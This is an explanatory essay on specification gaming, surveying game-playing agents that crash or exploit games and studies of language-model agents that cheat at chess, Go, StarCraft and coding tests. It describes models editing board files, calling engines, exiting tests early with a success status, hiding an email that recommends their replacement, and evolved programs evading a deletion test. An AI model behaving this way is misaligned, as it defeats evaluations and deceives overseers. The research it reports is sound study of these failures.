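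Human testers would have had trouble finding this crash because they instinctively avoid starving their heroes. An evolved player avoids starvation only if its genes or fixed rules make it do so, and it doesn't need to plan the whole sequence. In the Swarm AI, for example, genes that made units neglect food and hire often could have produced all six steps by chance. Salge and colleagues do not say which type of player found the crash, but they report that the Swarm AI was the best at finding bugs because it was simple and fast enough to play many more matches.

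Before the crash, the troop of −1 people also produced food and gold every turn, probably because the game multiplied the usual upkeep by −1. The trick could therefore have spread partly because it made players richer.

### Why crashing could spread

Salge and colleagues attribute the crashes to the way they selected players. Players that lost a match were more likely to be deleted, so being able to crash the game was an advantage. The size of that advantage depends on how they scored a crashed match, which they do not state.

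Suppose that a crashed match deletes nobody. A player that wins half its matches and never crashes the game has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, of surviving five matches. Another player crashes a fifth of its matches at random and wins half of the rest. It survives each match with probability

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

and all five with probability 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. It is no better at the game, but it is about two and a half times as likely to survive. A crash spares the opponent too, but the opponents change from match to match, while a player whose genes cause crashes benefits every time.

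Crashing helps even more if it happens mainly in matches that the player would have lost. That may have been true in Rise of Atlantis, since a player with starving heroes is probably doing badly. The table gives the chance of surviving five matches under three possible rules, for a player that crashes a fifth of its matches and would otherwise win half of them.

| What happens after a crash | Crashes at random | Crashes only when losing |
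|---|---|---|
| Nobody is deleted | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| The players repeat the match until one wins | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| The player that caused the crash is deleted | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Under the last rule, crashing never helps. A player that crashes only losing matches does as well as one that never crashes, and a player that crashes at random loses some matches it could have won. But to apply this rule, the experimenters would have to work out which player caused the crash, which is not obvious when the game fails during a battle between two armies.

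The explanation is plausible, but Salge and colleagues do not report how many players crashed the game or whether crashes became more common over the generations. An unfinished game has many bugs, and players that act partly at random will trigger some of them without any selection for crashing. Running the evolution again with crashes counted as losses would have helped to tell the two explanations apart.

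Lehman and colleagues describe better evidence that organisms can evolve to escape deletion. Charles Ofria was studying small self-copying programs and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy faster. He tested every mutant separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. The programs had evolved to recognise the test, which always used the same inputs, and to stop copying while it lasted.

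Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The programs then sometimes skipped the tasks that sped up their copying, and a program that skipped them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors. The programs' behaviour changed each time he changed the test, so it is fairly clear that the risk of deletion was shaping it.

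In a follow-up, *Relevant Information as a Formalised Approach to Evaluate Game Mechanics*, Salge and Mahlmann had each neural network play 1,000 games of a simpler battle game against an opponent that moved at random, and measured its performance as the fraction of games it won. If a crashed game counts as played, crashing lowers this score as much as losing does. The earlier method deleted losers, so a player only had to avoid defeat.

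### A tic-tac-toe move too far away

In another case, a crash led directly to a win. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 tournament in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin. The students wrote programs to play a version of tic-tac-toe that required five in a row on an infinite board.

Most entries used search, but one used a neural network that took the board as input and output the coordinates of its next move. The network was evolved with SANE (Symbiotic, Adaptive Neuro-Evolution). *Evolving Neural Networks to Play Go*, by Richards, Moriarty and Miikkulainen, also applied this method to Go on small boards.

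Because the board had no edges, the network had to be able to output a wide range of coordinates. Its designer used output units with an exponential function, so a small increase in the input greatly increased the output. With eˣ, for instance, an input of 9.2 gives a coordinate of about 10,000, and 11.5 gives about 100,000. Small random changes to the network could therefore place a move extremely far from the others.

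The evolved program won a lot of matches by playing on a very distant square right away. The other programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

This could happen if a program stored every square of a rectangular board. At one byte per square, a move 10,000 squares away in both directions would require about 100 megabytes of memory, more than most desktop computers had in 1997. A move ten times as far away would require 100 times as much, or 10 gigabytes. A program that stored only the occupied squares would need just a few more bytes for either move.

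If the board really was infinite, these moves were legal, although Lehman and colleagues call them "non-existent" and *Specification Gaming Examples* calls them invalid. They were poor moves, since a mark so far away neither helps build a row of five nor blocks the opponent's. Against a program that could store such a move, the network would in effect have given up its turn.

The move could work only because the tournament counted a crash as a loss for the program that crashed. This rule is a sensible way to deal with faulty entries, but it gives each player a reason to make the other crash. Exploits that change the result within the game do not depend on such a rule. For example, playfun used a bug to make an opposing hockey player disappear and force a draw.

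The published account appeared 21 years after the tournament and doesn't give the number of matches, the network's final place, or the opponents it faced while evolving. At least some of those opponents must have had the same weakness for evolution to favour distant moves.

### When a test returns no result

Dharna and colleagues distinguish faults in the reward from faults in the environment, and Rise of Atlantis seems to have had both. The game crashed when a hero hired no troops, which it allowed, and the selection method apparently made that crash useful. Checking for empty troops would prevent this crash, but other crashes would still be just as useful to a losing player.

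The same problem arises outside games when software scores a test that never properly took place. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment with GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. Each program's score depended on how closely its output matched the correct answers, which were stored in text files. One evolved program deleted those files. With no answers left to compare against, the scoring software gave every program a perfect score.

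In the other example, the researchers limited how much processor time each program could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, so they used no processor time and never reached the limit. This was closer to stalling than to crashing, but it also exploited a rule the researchers had written for programs that do some work.

AI models that write code can do something similar. When a program ends, it reports a status number, and zero conventionally means success. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists exiting early with a success status among the known ways to game a coding test. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) explains that this ends the testing process before it has checked any answers.

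Counting every failed run as a loss would remove the incentive to crash the game, but it would also punish agents for faults they did not cause. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, gives the example of software that was not fully installed before the agent started work. The system reports such failures separately instead of giving them a reward of zero.

Leaving failed runs out of the results creates its own problem, as *EasyPPO* found with unfinished answers. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that coding models' answers similarly drifted towards the length limit, about as fast when training ignored 30% of the cut-off answers as when it ignored them all. The best final results came from ignoring a cut-off answer only if it met further conditions, such as being neither wrong nor repetitive.

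## Language-model agents that change the game instead of playing it

The evolved players in Rise of Atlantis could affect the game only by sending orders to its server. A language-model agent with a command line may also be able to open the game's files or start other software. Its training text covers the rules of chess, how chess programs work and what people consider cheating.

A language-model agent can work out an exploit by reasoning within a single episode, whereas the seekers in the hide-and-seek experiment needed about 380 million episodes before they began surfing on boxes.

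Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, describe the difference formally. If a game allows a set of actions A_E, and access to a computer adds another set A_W, the agent chooses from

A = A_E ∪ A_W

The reward still depends only on the game, so a win counts the same whichever actions produced it. In Wordle, for example, A_E contains guesses at a hidden word, while A_W contains commands for listing folders and opening files. An agent can solve the puzzle by guessing well or by opening a file that holds the answer.

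Roth and colleagues planted openings of this kind in 21 text games and had 12 language models play each game in five series of three. The table gives the share of series in which a model used an opening at least once.

| Planted opening | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in the game's source code | 34.8% | 8–50% |
| A file with the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0–60% |
| A file with the solution | 12.7% | 0–56.3% |
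| A file that adds text to what the opponent sees | 3.8% | 0–31.4% |

Models used the bugs most often, perhaps because exploiting a quirk in the rules looks more like playing than opening an answer file does.

Three of the models also played Wordle in series of ten games. They often needed several games to find the answer file, but after using it once they almost always used it again. They repeated the trick because the record of earlier games, including the trick's success, stayed in the text they were working from. The models themselves did not change between games, unlike a reinforcement learner that forms a similar habit after a lucky accident.

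### Playing chess against Stockfish

The best-known case is *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 chess study by Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They told each model to play Black against a powerful chess engine and win, submitting its moves with a command. They also invited the model to look around first.

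The opponent was Stockfish, an open-source engine. *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a description of the task as "seemingly impossible", because Stockfish plays much better than any human or any model in the study.

According to TIME magazine, the researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model between 10 January and 13 February 2025. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its trials and DeepSeek R1 in 11%. No other model tried to cheat without a hint.

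GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tampered with the game only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. According to Chess.com's article *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, they then went from almost never tampering to doing so in more than two-thirds of games. The article also reports that the released version of o1 did not tamper with the game, although the preview version had. A later version of the study lists OpenAI's o3 as another model that tampers by default.

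Morris (2025) notes in *Sore loser* that some models used Stockfish itself to choose their moves. Others replaced the opposing engine or changed the stored position of the pieces. In one game, o1-preview was losing, so it edited the board to give itself a dominant position. Stockfish then resigned, as engines do in hopeless positions, and the model won.

Changing the game is different from making an illegal move by mistake, which language models sometimes do because they have tracked the board incorrectly. Such a mistake gives the model no advantage and may forfeit the game.

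Before editing the position, o1-preview wrote in its scratchpad, a text box for working things out, that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". Its reasoning therefore included the distinction between winning and winning fairly, and it followed the literal reading of its instructions.

The models that tried to change the game without a hint, R1, o1-preview and o3, are all reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried only after a hint. Since the hint was enough to make them try, a lack of skill does not fully explain why they didn't try without it.

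### Eight tasks outside games

The study by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tests more broadly whether reasoning training makes this behaviour more common. Five of its eight settings involve no coding.

| Setting | What counted as gaming the task |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Offering the feedback link less often to hostile customers than to friendly ones |
| Data entry | Making up an answer to a task whose description is missing |
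| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a replacement for the assistant |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Easy programming problems | Passing every test, including one that is wrong |
| Hard programming problems | The same |
| Multiple choice, with the scoring revealed | Choosing a wrong answer that will score highly |
| Multiple choice between actions | Choosing a harmful action that brings a high reward |

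A model might leave out a feedback link or hide an email for innocent reasons, so in those two settings the researchers compared two conditions and counted only the difference. For example, an assistant that hides emails about replacing the user's Slack assistant as often as emails about replacing itself gets a rate of zero.

Across models, the easy programming problems, the sales task and the multiple-choice questions with revealed scoring produced the most gaming.

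The researchers compared four pairs of models from before and after reasoning training. In one pair, DeepSeek R1, the model from the chess study, gamed the tasks 56% more often than DeepSeek V3. A pair of OLMo models showed the smallest increase, but that pair is a weaker test because the earlier model had already learned from the written reasoning of two other reasoning models.

Across the pairs, gaming rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings but only 43% in the others. The developers had done much of this training on maths and coding problems. During it, the models may have earned rewards for similar tricks, or they may have learned a general way of reasoning that leads to such tricks. The researchers could not see the leading models' training data, so they could not tell these explanations apart.

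Some of the increase also comes from greater ability, since models without the extra training sometimes could not get far enough in the data-entry task to game it.

Longer reasoning had a weaker effect. All six models tested this way gamed the tasks more at a high reasoning setting than at a low one, but for three of them the error bars overlapped. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, gamed the tasks at least as much with reasoning turned off as at any other setting, so long reasoning is not necessary for this behaviour.

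### An opponent no model could beat

Many people doubted that the chess study showed cheating in any ordinary sense. When a person is given an impossible task, looking for another way to complete it may be reasonable.

In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found good evidence for this objection. They repeated a later chess test by Dean Valentine, in which the agent could reach a chess engine through the computer it was playing on. Valentine's instructions said the test measured the ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". Phan and colleagues changed only that sentence, making it refer to chess ability "with other players".

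With the original wording, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra asked the engine for help in 90% of games and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 30%. With the new wording, the rates fell to 15% and 0%, so most of the behaviour in that test depended on one sentence that made the task look impossible.

The board games in *CheatBench* itself avoid this problem. The agent starts from one of 30 chess positions or 20 Go positions, all in its favour. The instructions describe the opponent as another model's agent, but it is actually the chess engine Stockfish or the strong Go program KataGo. Either program resigns once its position is hopeless. The agent has an hour and can restart up to six times.

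The instructions call the event a tournament for measuring playing ability and tell the agent to look through the files, one of which reveals a service that can rank moves. Trying to use this service or edit the game's files counts as cheating, even if the attempt fails, but merely finding the service does not.

| Model | Board games | All ten categories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
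| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 70% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |

Several models cheated often even though a fair win was available, so an impossible task cannot be the whole explanation. It may still be part of the explanation, because the positions were hard and a particular model may not have been able to find the win. Roth and colleagues made Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle harder in five stages, and most models used the planted loopholes more often at each stage.

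Three of the eight settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built, data entry and the two sets of programming problems, are also impossible to complete honestly. The researchers tried letting models skip an unsolvable item or stop with a special command. In the data-entry task, gaming fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. The option reduced gaming less in the programming problems. Averaged over the three settings, it greatly reduced gaming by OpenAI's and xAI's models but made little difference to the others, or slightly increased their rates.

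*CheatBench* also shows that a model's record in games predicts little about its behaviour elsewhere. DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated at chess or Go but always cheated in five other categories. The software that connects a model to its tools also affects how often it cheats. When Phan and colleagues replaced each developer's own software with a general-purpose system, the cheating rate in the board games rose from 25% to 57.5% for GPT-6 Astra and from 0% to 26.3% for Claude Opus 5, but fell from 30.6% to 13.9% for Kimi K3.

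This makes it hard to say whether newer models cheat less. OpenAI tested whether models facing difficult or impossible tasks would go beyond an authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

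Astra still sought an engine's help in a quarter of the *CheatBench* games, so staying within an authorised target does not guarantee fair play. Over a longer period, newer models may even have become more likely to cheat. On four *CheatBench* tasks, none of them a game, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than three later models and cheated less often when they did find one.

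### Told to win, but not how

The Palisade researchers told models to win and did not forbid editing the game. Critics argued that changing a game file is not cheating in many normal situations, especially when the instructions invite the player to look around. Defenders replied that chess has well-known rules and that the models had learned them.

Explicit bans help test the critics' argument, since a ban should stop a model that tampers only because nobody has ruled it out. Phan and colleagues added one of two short reminders to the instructions for their chess games. The figures without a reminder also include Go, so the comparison between games with and without one is rough.

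| Model | No reminder (chess and Go) | "Do your own work" (chess) | "Don't cheat!" (chess) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 27% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 73% | 87% |

The critics' argument could explain Astra's behavior but not Gemini's, since Gemini kept seeking an engine's help in most games after being told not to cheat. Astra's zeros do not prove that it had treated engine help as permitted, because an explicit ban also signals that someone may be checking, as Phan and colleagues point out. They left bans out of most of their tasks because people rarely list every dishonest way to do a job.

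Bans had a similar partial effect in the other studies. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues named the exploit available in each setting and told models not to use it, which someone assigning a real task usually could not do. Gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had started low. Gaming almost disappeared in the sales task but declined only modestly in the programming tasks. Roth and colleagues found that forbidding unintended behaviour reduced the use of planted openings for all five models they tested, but did not end it.

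A more general appeal to honesty might also work. echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a pilot in which GPT-6 Astra used the opponent's engine in three of ten games. In another ten, the instructions included a 95-word agreement based on honesty and integrity that didn't mention engines. Astra used the engine in none of those games and lost all ten. But the pilot is too small to show that the agreement made the difference. If Astra was going to cheat in three of the 20 games whatever the instructions said, all three would have been in the group without the agreement about one time in ten.

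Roth and colleagues told some models that they would be punished for losing, and others that they would be replaced. Neither threat made much difference, and the Claude and Gemini models used the loopholes less under greater pressure.

Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. Across all of *CheatBench*, they cheated in 74.6% of the episodes in which they said they suspected a test of their honesty, and in 62.3% of the rest. This does not show that suspicion encourages cheating, because an agent has to find the bait before it can suspect it or take it, which makes the two more likely to occur in the same episodes.

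### Hundreds of runs of one task

With 200 trials per model, the chess study's margin of error would put o1-preview's true rate between about 30% and 44%, and R1's between about 7% and 15%. The difference between the two is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

The larger weakness is that all those trials used much the same task, and repeating a task with the same instructions can't reveal how much the results depend on the wording. In the replication of Valentine's test, changing one sentence of the instructions moved Astra's rate by 75 percentage points, far more than the margin of error in either study.

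That replication had only 20 games for each model and wording. Astra's drop from 18 games to three is too large to attribute to chance. Fable's drop from six games to none is less certain, and zero in 20 games is not strong evidence that it never cheats. A model that cheats in 14% of games would still have about a 5% chance of playing 20 games without cheating.

The eight-setting study protects against this problem by varying the task. Its programming settings use 80 different problems, although the sales setting repeats the same instructions 100 times. Its main findings, such as the increase after reasoning training, appear in most of the settings, so it is better evidence than the chess study for a general tendency. It is weaker evidence about games, because its tasks had no opponent and no game position for the models to edit.

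### Borrowing a better player

In October 2026, a model gamed the StarSkirmish tournament without touching the game's files. In StarSkirmish, language models write programs to play the strategy game StarCraft: Brood War. Each model has an hour to write its program in C++, and the program must play as the Protoss, one of the game's three factions. Some human-written programs also compete.

*直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that GPT-6 Astra struggled all day on 3 October in a StarCraft AI contest. It then downloaded Stardust, a strong Protoss program that Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen had developed in 2020, and entered that code in the contest. The organiser, Kai McPheeters, restored an earlier version of Astra's program to remove what he considered contaminated code, then let the program back in. A few hours later, he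 reported that the repaired program could beat top competitors.

Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) attributes Astra's cheating to frustration. A simpler explanation is that Astra had the goal of winning and access to better code. Programmers often reuse published code, and Astra's solution would have been sensible in most jobs. It was cheating here because the contest was meant to compare programs that the models wrote themselves.

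If McPheeters's later report is right, Astra did not need the borrowed code to compete, so this task was not impossible either. But a single incident can't be used to estimate how often models would do the same.

### Little evidence on stalling

Stalling by language-model players is poorly documented. The studies above looked for tampering, outside help and planted exploits, and a model that played for time would not have counted as cheating in any of them. The lack of reported stalling in these studies is therefore weak evidence that language models do not stall.

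Most of these experiments also gave models little reason to stall. An agent told only to win gains nothing by leaving a game unfinished, because a loss is no worse. In the Go games in *CheatBench*, for example, an agent wins only if its opponent resigns. Two passes in a row or reaching the eight-move limit does not count as a win.

A model could benefit from stalling if losing were penalized more than leaving a game unfinished. Roth and colleagues came close to creating this incentive when they told models that they would be punished for losing, since their games also end at a turn limit. But they recorded only wins and the use of planted openings, so a model that deliberately ran out its turns would look the same in their results as one that tried to win and failed.

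These experiments also reveal little about glitches in commercial games such as Pokémon. An agent that can only press buttons cannot edit a file or call an engine. It would have to find a glitch by chance while playing, as the Q*bert agent did, or recall one that human players had described in its training text.

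## Empowerment: a drive to keep options open, and what it predicts

Every agent described so far had an objective tied to its task, such as a score, a match result or an instruction to win. An agent without such an objective could still avoid game over if it were driven to stay able to affect the game, because a player who has lost no longer can. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire proposed such a drive, which they called empowerment and summed up as "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

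Empowerment is an intrinsic motivation, meaning it depends only on the agent's relation to its surroundings, not on an outside score. Taken literally, its definition predicts that a losing player would pause the game. This link is an inference, as none of the documented pauses, loops or crashes came from an agent with this drive. Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani have written many of the papers on empowerment, but neither appears to have connected it with pausing or bugs. Salge also led the study in which evolved players crashed Rise of Atlantis, but that study selected players by their match results.

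### Options as a goal

Designers usually write a new objective for each task and then adjust it until the system behaves well. Klyubin and colleagues looked to biology for a single objective that would suit any agent. An animal cannot learn from a fatal mistake, and in a companion paper, *Empowerment* (2005), they argued that evolution's feedback through death is hardly sufficient to teach a species what to do. A general sense of which situations are promising would help an animal before it made such a mistake.

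Many things that animals and people strive for give them more options. Sugar gives a bacterium more time to move around, high status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money lets a person do more things. Similarly, Othello strategy advanced when players discovered the value of mobility, the number of moves available to a player, and learned to seek positions that increased it.

Counting moves is too crude, though, because different moves can have the same result and one move can have several. An agent with a hundred moves has no control if it always perceives the same result. It has two options if it can reliably bring about two results that it can tell apart.

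Whether two results differ depends on what the agent can sense. A reader who turns a page sees the same text whichever hand they use, but the two movements feel different. Klyubin and colleagues therefore defined an agent's control entirely through its own sensors.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject, say that research has not yet settled the hypothesis that evolved organisms behave as if they were maximising empowerment. The measure can still be useful for artificial agents even if organisms do not behave this way.

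### Measuring options in bits

Imagine that an agent carries out a sequence of n actions and then makes an observation. If someone could work out from the observation alone which actions the agent had taken, the actions carried a lot of information into it. Mutual information measures how much:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here A is the action sequence and S is the observation at the end. H(S) is the uncertainty about the observation before the actions are known, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once they are known. The unit is the bit, so two equally likely possibilities carry 1 bit of uncertainty and four carry 2 bits.

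This quantity depends on how often the agent uses each sequence. An agent that always does the same thing sends no information, however many options it has. Empowerment measures what the agent could do, so it takes the best case:

E = maxₚ I(A; S)

The maximum is over all probability distributions p on the n-action sequences, and its value is the n-step empowerment of the agent's current state. Information theorists call such a maximum the capacity of a channel, such as the amount of data a noisy telephone line can carry. Here the channel runs from the agent's actions, through the world, to the agent's sensors.

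In a deterministic game, each sequence has only one outcome, so H(S | A) is zero. H(S) is largest when all the reachable outcomes are equally likely, which gives a simple formula:

E = log₂ N

N is the number of different observations the agent can reach in n steps. In Klyubin and colleagues' first example, an agent on an endless grid can move in four directions or stay put, and it senses its own position. It can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 squares in n steps. Its empowerment is therefore 2.32 bits for one step, which gives it 5 squares, and 5.93 bits for five steps, which give it 61.

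If the game involves chance, researchers usually find the maximum with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with every action sequence equally likely and calculates how far each one's outcomes differ from the average. It then raises the probability of the more distinctive sequences and repeats until the result stops changing.

Maximizing over action distributions matters when most actions do the same thing. Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, give the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and one to another. If the agent chose evenly among the actions, the mutual information between action and resulting state would be only about 0.08 bits. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because it could choose the one different action half the time. A pause button therefore counts as a full option even if it is one input among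 many.

### A losing game of Tetris

The following version of Tetris is invented for illustration and does not come from the empowerment papers. The player looks one step ahead and can always tell the resulting screens apart.

| State | What the player can reach in one step | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy position | Four different positions or the pause screen | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits |
| On the brink | Game over or the pause screen | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
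| Paused | The pause screen or the game it interrupted | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| Game over | Only the game-over screen | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |

Suppose the player always moves to the state with the most empowerment. While the stack is low, the next position has 2.32 bits of empowerment and the pause screen has only 1, so the player keeps playing. If it paused at that point, it would resume immediately. When the player is about to lose, every move except pausing leads to a state with 0 bits, so it pauses.

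It then has no reason to stay paused or to resume, since the pause screen and the brink both have 1 bit of empowerment. If it resumes, it pauses again on the next step, so it never loses. Looking two steps ahead does not break the tie, because from either state the player can reach the pause screen, the brink and game over, which gives each state log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of empowerment.

Suppose that pressing Start on the brink of losing works only half the time, because the piece may land first. If both actions are equally likely, the mutual information is 0.31 bits, and pressing Start 40% of the time raises it to its maximum of 0.32. The pause screen keeps its full 1 bit because nothing falls there, so the player should now stay paused, as playfun did in Tetris.

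However, the reason would differ from playfun's. The clocks that probably made playfun pause would add nothing to empowerment if they ran at the same rate whatever the player did, because they would carry no information about the player's actions.

#### A restart button

Many console games let a player start again after losing. If the game-over screen in the example offered a restart, the player could stay there or begin a new game, so the screen would have 1 bit of empowerment. For a player about to lose, losing would then be as good as pausing, so the aversion to losing would vanish.

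With two steps of lookahead, losing would give the player more empowerment than staying paused, at 2.81 bits compared with 1.58. From the game-over screen, the player could reach seven outcomes: that same screen, the opening position of a new game, four positions after it, and the new game's pause screen.

Jung and colleagues found a related effect in a simulated taxi that carries passengers around a small grid. Delivering a passenger ends the episode and returns the taxi to the centre with a new passenger. This reset raised the empowerment of the squares near the destination because it gave the taxi a new way to affect its surroundings. Empowerment therefore predicts that the player will pause forever only if losing is final or the restart is too far ahead for the player to take into account.

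#### Avoiding a win

A win can also end the game. If nothing happens after the final screen, a player has 0 bits of empowerment after winning, just as after losing, so an agent that maximizes empowerment would pause or make a different move when it is one move from winning.

An agent trained on rewards that weight wins and losses equally has a reason to stall only when it is more likely to lose than to win. If a player stalled just as readily when it was certain to win, that would be better evidence of a drive to keep options open. The Tetris player had no win within reach, so its pause could come from either ordinary rewards or such a drive.

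### Bugs that open doors and bugs that freeze the game

The same reasoning applies to faults in a game. A bug that lets a character slip through a wall lets the player reach new places, so it raises empowerment. Box surfing in hide-and-seek would raise it too, since it took the seekers over walls that had kept them out. An agent driven by empowerment would favour such faults if they lay within its horizon and it could predict their effects. Researchers often compute empowerment from a model of what each action does, and a model based only on ordinary play might leave the fault out.

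By contrast, a bug that freezes the game reduces empowerment to 0, because every input leaves the same picture on the screen. A player driven by empowerment would avoid the crash while healthy and be indifferent between crashing and losing once it was losing. Empowerment therefore does not predict the deliberate use of crashes. Selection by match results remains a better explanation for the crashes in Rise of Atlantis.

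Being able to crash the game can raise a player's empowerment even if the player never does it. If a healthy player in the Tetris example could also freeze the game, it would have six possible outcomes instead of five, and its empowerment would rise from 2.32 bits to 2.58. A player that seeks empowerment might therefore stay close to the bug without triggering it.

The prediction also changes if the agent can act outside the game. A language-model agent with a command line can still open files or restart the program after the game crashes, so its empowerment would not fall to 0. It might rise if the crash gave the agent access to something new.

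Scoring loops fit the theory less well. If the agent cannot sense its score, collecting the same points again adds no options. If it can, a boat near a target has an extra option, because it can hit the target or leave it alone. But a high score is no better than a low one unless it lets the player do more, so empowerment gives the boat no particular reason to keep circling.

### Players that push boxes and flee ghosts

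In *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv tested a player driven by empowerment in simplified versions of Pac-Man and Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. They gave it the rules of each game but no goal or score.

Their player uses two horizons. It considers sequences of n moves, then estimates what it could still do in another m moves after each sequence. It groups sequences that lead to similar futures and keeps the most promising one from each group.

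In one Sokoban level, a box blocked a doorway between two rooms. The player had to choose two of the 256 possible four-move sequences. With a second horizon of three moves, the box ended up either beside the door or pushed into the doorway in 95.3% of the outcomes over 1,000 runs. A person who expected an unknown task next might well clear the door too.

With a second horizon of five moves, the player usually left the box alone. In 92.7% of the outcomes, it stood just below the box, where it could still push the box to either side later. From there it could reach 38 different states (5.25 bits), compared with 31 (4.95 bits) if it cleared the door immediately.

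That is the closest any of these experiments comes to a stall. The player put off a useful action because it would have closed off alternatives. However, Anthony and colleagues report only a four-move plan in a level that nobody could lose, so the result does not show that the player would wait indefinitely.

A harder level contained three boxes that a careless push could trap for good. The player chose four of about 268 million possible 14-move sequences, and only 13 of the 268 million fully recovered a box. Over 100 runs, it found a full recovery for the three boxes 81%, 43% and 69% of the time, respectively. It did this without being told to rescue them, because a trapped box leaves fewer states within reach.

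#### Surviving in Pac-Man

The Pac-Man game had three ghosts, no pills and no points. Anthony and colleagues measured how many steps the player survived but did not make survival its goal. A captured player could still see the maze but could no longer move, so its empowerment was zero.

With no second horizon, the player did not try to avoid the ghosts, and planning more moves ahead did not help. It treated being caught as one more state it could reach, no worse than a state with a way out. A second horizon of one move improved survival, and longer ones improved it further.

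This is why, in the Tetris example, the 1 bit of empowerment on the brink of losing includes game over as one of the two options. The player avoids losing only because it compares how much empowerment it would have after each move, which amounts to a second horizon of one step. A player that only valued having many outcomes within reach might choose the one that ends the game.

The Pac-Man player's calculations also often led it to move back and forth between two squares until a ghost was directly behind it. That ghost then became completely predictable, which gave the player more control over what happened next. According to Anthony and colleagues, the player also gained a constant option to let itself be caught. It did not move back and forth like this when other ghosts were close enough to surround it.

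These results are good evidence that an agent driven to keep its options open can survive without being rewarded for survival. But Pac-Man suits the theory unusually well, because capture removes every option and nothing else in this version matters. The game also had no pause button, which would have directly tested whether an empowerment-driven player stalls.

Anthony and colleagues also showed that empowerment depends on how predictable the results of moves are, as well as how many moves are available. A player on top of a wall could stay there or drop into the room on either side, with no way back up. When both rooms were ordinary, the empowered player always dropped and chose each room about half the time. When the controls in the eastern room had a 50% chance of being rotated, the player always chose the western room. The rotation made the results of moves harder to predict without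 reducing their number, and a simpler player that counted moves hardly changed its behaviour.

### Estimating empowerment from pixels

Calculating empowerment exactly soon becomes impractical, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact calculation with a guessing task. A neural network looks at the starting state s and the final state s′ and guesses the actions a between them. If q(a | s, s′) is the probability it gives to the actions the agent really took, then

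I(A; S′) ≥ H(A) + average of log q(a | s, s′)

The last term is zero when the guesses are perfect, which means the final state retains all the information in the actions. Poor guesses make the term negative and lower the estimate. Because the right-hand side never exceeds the true mutual information, the method can search for action sequences that raise this lower bound without first learning a full model of the game.

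Mohamed and Rezende checked the method in rooms with at most 400 states, where they could calculate the exact answer. The most empowered places were the same under the method and the exact calculation, such as the centre of a large room or the area near two doors. They then used the method with a five-step horizon in settings too large for exact calculation. In a maze that was filling with lava, the agent walled itself into a corridor. In another room, it was drawn first to a key and then to the door the key opened.

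The agent also learned to escape from a predator, although capture did not end the simulation and only moved the agent to a random location. This random restart gives the agent little control, because its earlier actions have little effect on where it reappears. In the Tetris example, a restart removed the aversion to losing because it reliably began a new game, which gave the agent another option.

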